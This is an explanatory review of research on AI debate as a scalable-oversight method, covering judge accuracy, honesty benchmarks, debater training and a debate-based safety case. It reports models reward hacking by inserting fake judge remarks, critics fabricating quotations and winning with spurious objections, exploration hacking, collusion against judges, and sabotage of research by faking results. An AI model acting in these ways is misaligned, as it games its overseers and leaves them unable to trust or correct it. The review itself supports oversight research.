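This figure doesn't apply directly to real debates, partly because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not answer the new version or point out its fallacies. The study therefore tests whether judges notice manipulation on their own. Debate is supposed to protect judges by letting an opponent expose manipulation, which the study does not test.

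In debates about four mystery stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two mysteries may simply have been easier. If the two groups were about the same size, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall.

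Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that telling all judges to look for physical evidence could help. The improvement might be smaller than that difference, though, because the people who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with.

### Weaker models as judges

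Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would prefer to use a weaker model they trust. Carro and colleagues had such models judge their debates. This table shows the accuracy of judges that were not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
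| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are too large to put down to chance. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they learned little from the debates. After the debates, Gemma, the weakest model in the table, did about as well as it would have by guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Sonnet may have been too close to Opus in ability for debate to help, and Gemma too weak to evaluate the arguments. But this doesn't explain why debate helped people, who were presumably the furthest from Opus in ability. A simpler explanation is that the people lacked the facts but could follow the arguments.

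The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false belief about the general subject. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result with GPT-4o judges given human profiles, including beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. However, GPT-4o was also the debater, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

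Elasky and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. In their experiments, a proposer model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and a critic then said whether it agreed and why. The judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem and the solution, so the debaters' only advantage over it was skill. Elasky and colleagues compared this debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

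Judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The evaluation also measured how often a judge that reached the right verdict had tested the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge tested the solution, consultancy | Judge tested the solution, debate |
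|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.)

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more.

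The Gemini result is striking because the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the debater could solve 62.5%. A critic can point to a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule, and the judge can check that square, which is the kind of help the theory of debate predicts. The code results may be less reliable, since one gain depended heavily on the judge's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. Debate therefore needs fewer resources, but these experiments don't test the long chains of argument that make it powerful in Irving and colleagues' theorem. They also don't test a hostile critic, because the critic could choose its side and had no reason to lie.

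### Measuring the reward for honesty

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a protocol. Suppose an AI adviser chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the adviser is usually honest, she will be right most of the time, although she has no protection if it starts lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much more an agent would earn by arguing for the truth. (*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.)

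They call this the *agent score difference*:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that she gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. If their difference is zero, an agent is as likely to convince the judge by lying as by telling the truth.

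We can estimate this for the COVID-19 study by treating the share of judges who chose an answer as a probability. Consultants succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference of 0.29 in natural log probability. In debates, the true answer won 70% of the time and the false one 30%, a difference of 0.85. If an agent had earned points only for matching the judges' first answers, the difference would have been about 0.50. Questioning a consultant barely changed the judges' accuracy, but it made lying considerably more rewarding.

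Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test with 100 school mathematics questions. Stronger models, some of which had a calculator, argued to a GPT-4o mini judge. Debate rewarded honesty most, and consultancy rewarded it less than scoring agents against the judge's unaided opinion did. Consultancy also did worse than a version where the judge read one argument and couldn't ask questions. The researchers conclude that talking to the judge gives an adviser more opportunities to manipulate it.

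Honesty had a larger advantage in debates between more persuasive agents, as Khan and colleagues also found. Extra turns made no significant difference, perhaps because the questions were too simple to need them.

The benchmark can compare very different protocols, but it needs questions with known answers and agents that lie on request. A model told to argue for a wrong answer may be a poor substitute for one that has learned which lies persuade judges.

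### Whether lying is harder

The 2018 proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In most of the experiments, the "liar" is the debater with the wrong answer, and it may believe what it says. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, instead asked what models believed before making them debate. They used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and counted an answer as a belief if the model kept to it when the wording changed.

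Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the premise. But the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it shared the debaters' moral views, they would win more often when defending those views, even if arguing against them was no harder. In direct comparisons, the models' arguments against their own beliefs received higher ratings for quality than their arguments for them.

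When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that the judge's description suggested she would favor, even if they believed the opposite. An agent trying to win would do the same. The experiment can't show whether debate would correct this, because there was no right answer for the judge to reach.

### Multi-agent debate

Another line of research uses the name "debate". In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The group's answer is usually the one most of them give. There may be no judge, and every model's task is to find the right answer.

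When models debate a question, much of the improvement can come from pooling their answers, because a majority vote cancels out some of their independent mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that if criticism doesn't help the models correct themselves, discussion leaves each model's expected accuracy unchanged, and any gain comes from the vote. Training can make the criticism more useful, but the benefit soon levels off. The models' answers also become more alike as they debate, which makes the vote less useful.

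Carro and colleagues found that individual judges of debates were right 61% of the time, while groups were right 65.3% of the time when they voted and gave more weight to confident members. A simple majority of three independent judges, each with 61% accuracy, would be right about 66% of the time. Pooling votes is therefore enough to explain the groups' improvement, and discussion after the debate had no clear added benefit.

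Discussion could also do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personalities.

### Whether anyone was playing to win

The proofs apply to agents that choose their best available strategy. In the judge experiments of 2025 and 2026 described here, nobody trained the debaters to win. They received or chose a side and followed instructions. Khan and colleagues came closer to training debaters to win by selecting the more persuasive arguments, but this is much weaker than training a model on thousands of verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did train debaters on a judge's verdicts.

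The debaters also couldn't stake points on the verdict, spend points to continue, or earn anything by conceding. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and critic could both win, so the game was not zero-sum. These experiments therefore provide evidence about judges and the arguments that existing models produce, but not about whether wagers would make the agents more honest.

These tests also provide little evidence about agents far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both sides in four oversight games. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it became less likely to succeed in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. The researchers also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and acknowledged that advanced agents might work together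 to deceive the judge.

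## Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it, or that agents who reach it will stay honest once people rely on them. If Bob can't find Alice's faults, agreeing with whatever she says can be an equilibrium too. Training makes behavior that scored well more common, so the strategy the agents learn depends on how they behave at the start, what they happen to try and how reliable the scores are.

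### Prover-estimator debate with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train both agents in prover-estimator debate, where Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Guan and Hou used Llama 3.2 1B for both roles, and later tried Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a QuALITY reading question was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as the judge, and each verdict was the majority result of several checks.

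After every round of debates, Guan and Hou trained Bob directly to bring his estimates closer to the judge's answers, as measured by the quadratic score. He got no reward for beating Alice. They updated Alice every fifth round, rewarding her for finding sub-claims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct answers, and penalizing her for moving too far from the original model.

Neither agent learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model hardly changed. With the larger models, Bob's scores still fluctuated and Alice's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates were all near 50% even though he could read the passage.

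According to the paper's abstract, the agents converged on strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses or convey no information. The results don't show any exploitation, since Alice barely changed. Yet a Bob who always says 50% would be easy to exploit. Under the original protocol's payoffs, an Alice who knew whether the last sub-claim was true could gain half a point by saying that his estimate was too low or too high. Alice gained nothing from such a weak opponent, which suggests that she lacked the ability or the training to use the incentives.

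Guan and Hou instead blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, and say scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The larger models are weak evidence for this. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds, which would include only 24 updates to Alice if the schedule was the same. Guan and Hou also describe two comparisons, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which Bob picks the sub-claim to attack, but they report no results for either. If both had also failed to learn, the protocol would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

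The best explanation is therefore that the models were weak and had too little training. Alice's incoherent sub-claims made the judge's answers noisy, so Bob had little to learn from and Alice's rewards depended mostly on chance. A weak estimator was part of the problem, but a better one would not have taught Alice to write a coherent argument. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that Alice knows the answers to her sub-claims and has a stable argument. Guan and Hou don't claim that it does. They never tested obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle.

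### Training debaters to win

A model with eight billion parameters can learn a simpler kind of debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B on questions from the same set. Two copies of the model defended different answers in two speeches each, quoting from a story that the judge couldn't see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts to make its stated confidence more accurate.

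The model began by imitating debates between people and between copies of GPT-4, then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of a speech, and the debate continued from both. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs of speeches this way.

The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before this training. The judge's accuracy also rose by four points, although the debaters were not rewarded for improving it. After a lone consultant was trained, the judge sided with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

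After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that having an opponent discourages tricks that work on only one judge.

Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge could read. These figures are averages over all stages of training.

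| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who was right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants with opposite answers, in separate sessions whose results were averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge gained seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate from hearing two consultants argue opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. The judge did just as well when each debater gave only one speech and nobody could reply. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that debate works because agents refute each other's lies.

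It also couldn't show whether an agent would choose to tell the truth, because the researchers assigned the answers the model defended, and training rewarded it for defending a wrong answer well. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the researchers, said the work so far had made supervisors more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

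### Debate as a source of rewards

Google DeepMind came closer to that goal in August 2026 with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Elasky and colleagues had already studied whether an untrained critic could help a weaker judge reward correct solutions, and DeepMind trained the critic too. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. As Alice, it solved a competition mathematics problem and chose its own answer. As Bob, it wrote a critique. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during training, judged each solution by voting eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the share she lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

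When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). She inserted fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob as critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and it stayed near the peak as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

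Some of this stability may reflect slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so each step changed her less. Slower learning wouldn't easily explain why she stopped impersonating the judge, though. The researchers did only four runs with debate and three without it, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference in peak accuracy.

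Bob did not learn to be honest. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He did this because his reward favored it. He earns almost nothing for confirming a correct solution, but an eighth of a point if he quibbles and wins one vote in eight. Allowing draws might have removed this incentive, but preliminary runs with draws did no better than training without a critic.

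Bob also found ways to fool the judge. Before the researchers limited his critiques to 150 words, he wrote at length and won almost every debate. They think debate training will probably produce this behavior unless something restrains the players. They also describe a parallel experiment with a Qwen model, in which solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When DeepMind weakened its own judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge, though she used capital letters and accusations in her replies.

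Debate training can therefore make Alice more accurate while making Bob less honest. This may not matter to someone who needs only Alice's answers and discards Bob after training. But in the 2023 scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, so a Bob who always objects would be useless.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily writing that she was supposed to get the problem wrong. Training overcame the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This supports the hope that rewards can matter more than an agent's original motives. However, the researchers acknowledge that an instruction is much easier to overcome than a goal that a model has learned.

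### Critics in training for proofs

A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so the reward has to come from someone or something that reads the argument rather than checking only the final answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how developers trained NVIDIA's Nemotron model to write proofs for olympiad problems. They used 9,597 problems, and each training batch contained 16 attempts at each of 128 problems. The reward improved rapidly, as did the model's results on 133 other proof problems, which GPT-5.5 graded.

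Nemotron's rewards largely follow those Shao and colleagues designed in 2025 for DeepSeekMath-V2, where a verifier grades each proof and lists its faults, and a counter-critique checks whether those faults are real. This removes the reward for inventing objections, which DeepMind's Bob learned to do. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that writes the proofs also earns part of its reward for assessing its own work accurately. The Nemotron developers dropped the self-assessment reward and rewarded only the proof.

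Critics can therefore help train models on work that has no simple answer to check. But these critics don't gain when the proof writer loses, so their success is little evidence of whether a zero-sum debate would make either side honest.

### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

The agents in these experiments had to learn by trial and error what would persuade their judge. Most proofs about debate leave this problem out because they assume the agents already know how the judge decides.

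Earlier work by Chen and colleagues in 2024 and by Buzaglo and colleagues in 2025 did consider learning, but in a game with fixed payoffs that the agents play repeatedly. Both papers give efficient *no-regret* strategies. An agent's regret is how much less it earned than it would have with the best single strategy, and under these strategies the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If both agents play this way, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, but their latest behaviour may not. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors can keep cycling through the three moves while using each a third of the time. This matters because developers release the latest version of a model, not the average of all its versions.

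*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* drops the assumptions that the payoffs are fixed and that the equilibrium answer is correct. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, Alice proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they hear the judge's verdict. They know the set of possible judges but not which one they have, and nobody tells them the right answer. The paper counts how many wrong answers Alice proposes.

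This example adapts one from the paper to code review. Every round is about the same program. Alice can say that it works or that it fails, and she can cite either a test log or the documentation. The judge understands only one of these sources and, if Alice cites it, reaches the right verdict whatever Bob says. If she cites the other, the judge believes Bob. Neither debater knows which source the judge understands.

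If Bob always contradicts Alice, she loses every round until she gives the right answer and cites the right source. She tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average first, so she gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the wrong source. She then wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake forever.

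Judged by his worst case, a common standard, this lazy Bob is playing as well as he can. An Alice with the right answer and an unbeatable argument would defeat any Bob in every round, so all his strategies have the same worst case. The paper therefore measures Bob by a form of regret that counts only the rounds he could have won. It proves that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two agents' regrets.

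Regret isn't a perfect guide either. In another example, the debaters know the answer to every question except one, which may come up repeatedly. All the answers they know are "no". For each new question there are two arguments for "no". One always works, and the other works only if Bob lets it. Alice can't tell which is which, so she can guarantee only that she loses no more than half the rounds on average. She can meet this guarantee while giving wrong answers half the time. Debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes make at most one, on the question they can't answer.

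The paper concludes that it can be better for debaters to cooperate than to oppose each other, but its example doesn't show that opponents can't learn. An opposed Alice who always gave the answers she knew would also make at most one mistake and meet the same guarantee. The example shows that the guarantee is too loose to rule out dishonesty. Telling self-interested agents to cooperate wouldn't work either, because they don't care how many mistakes they make.

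The paper's other main result bounds the number of mistakes cooperating debaters make when the judge is sometimes wrong. Suppose they would make at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the debaters always have a strategy that keeps their expected number of mistakes to 16*dk* or fewer. For some sets of possible judges, *k* wrong verdicts can force them to make on the order of *dk* mistakes.

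In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each prediction. If *k* of these answers are false, a good learner makes about *k* mistakes, plus a number that grows only with the square root of *k*. If 1% of the answers are false, its error rate therefore approaches 1% over a long enough series. Debaters who hear only verdicts can do several times worse. If *d* is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, their error rate could stay at 10%, give or take a constant factor.

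A simpler example in the paper shows why. The answer to every question is the same, but the debaters don't know what it is. They can have four different debates about each question, and one of the four misleads even a reliable judge. They can't tell which, so a reliable verdict is right three quarters of the time. This is enough to learn the answer after fewer than nine mistakes on average. Now suppose a third of the verdicts are unreliable and always wrong. Verdicts are then right 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, and the debaters learn nothing from them. While this lasts, *k* unreliable verdicts spread over 3*k* questions cause 1.5*k* mistakes on average.

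These examples are worst cases, and the results on wrong verdicts cover only cooperating debaters. But DeepMind's judge made many mistakes even though the debaters weren't cooperating.

### The safety case, claim by claim

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. The model in the sketch is somewhat better than people at AI research. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a task that would take people a week or two, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't depends on four claims.

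The developer needs to show that training has reached the equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do much better with any other set of behaviours. This first requires a proof that realistic agents could play such an equilibrium. The theorem on prover-estimator debate partly provides one, but its method of constructing Bob requires the true answers. The developer also needs evidence that training has stopped improving the agents. DeepMind found some evidence by pitting each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both improved at first, then levelled off about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling.

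But agents can also stop improving because they never try something better. When a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it, the sketch calls this *exploration hacking*. Suppose Bob could expose a certain kind of lie but does so only once in a million debates on average. There is a 90% chance that he never does it in 100,000 debates. If he never does, the curves would look just as flat as if he had reached the best strategy.

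The sketch suggests several ways to look for missed rewards. A developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob to see whether he finds a way to lower her reward. Bob might hold back in this test too, so the developer could also take the best of many attempts by a trusted model and compare its reward with his. Other methods inspect the model's internal workings. The sketch offers no way to get a reliable guarantee from any of these methods and describes this as a major gap. DeepMind's test with the instruction to answer wrongly doesn't fill the gap, because Alice did not try to resist training in that test.

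**The game rewards correct answers.** The sketch compares debate with an ideal process in which the judge considers every possible argument. Debate should give nearly the same answers, and those answers should nearly always be true. Theory supports the comparison when arguments are stable, but some good judgements about which experiment to try may have no step-by-step argument. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so Alice could use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims.

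The answers also depend on the judge. According to the sketch, random errors should cancel out in training, but systematic ones are a concern. That concern is reasonable, since judges of untrained debates were often wrong and DeepMind's Bob quickly learned to exploit his judge's preference for long critiques. In practice, the judge would usually be a model that imitates people, and the developer would have to show that this model wasn't deliberately misrepresenting them. The sketch suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, though debaters might also use this to avoid questions that would expose them.

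A model that was honest in training might not stay honest in use, because it might meet unfamiliar situations or might have behaved well only because it was being trained. Under the sketch, the developer would keep training the model by making every answer and action the subject of a debate and regularly updating the model on the results. The closest evidence is that accuracy in DeepMind's experiment held up through many further steps of training. Those tests used new problems of the same kind, so they don't show what would happen in a new setting. None of the training experiments described here tested a model in actual use.

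**The deployment can tolerate the remaining errors.** Let *H* be the most harm that one decision can do, *m* the number of decisions between updates, and *ε* the share of decisions that are still wrong at equilibrium. After *T* decisions, the total harm is at most of order

*Hm*√*T* + *HεT*.

The square-root term comes from the time it takes to correct new mistakes. It only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so its average per decision shrinks. The other term grows in proportion to *T*, and more training of the same kind won't remove it. The developer must therefore either make *ε* very small or choose a setting in which a single decision can't do much harm.

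The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as possible and argues that sabotage would take many errors. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of error, and it takes 30 errors to produce a convincing false paper. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

Current error rates are much higher than 1%. At its best, DeepMind's debate-trained model got a quarter of its problems wrong, which would mean about 250 errors in 1,000 actions. Most of these were probably ordinary mistakes, but the calculation in the sketch treats them like sabotage.

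A low average error rate would not be enough either, because errors may not be independent. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and sabotages every step of the hundredth has an error rate of 1%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to build on one another, but copies of the same model might all choose the same moment to misbehave. The sketch therefore has the company use a paper only if it survives several debates. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate, it would survive three only once in a thousand times, but a paper that exploits a blind spot in the judge might survive them all.

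None of this works where one action could be disastrous, since the harm would come before the next training update. For those cases, the sketch suggests holding the debate before the agent acts, to choose among several candidate actions. The sketch expresses little confidence that this would be enough, and it doesn't present the overall argument as strong with current techniques.
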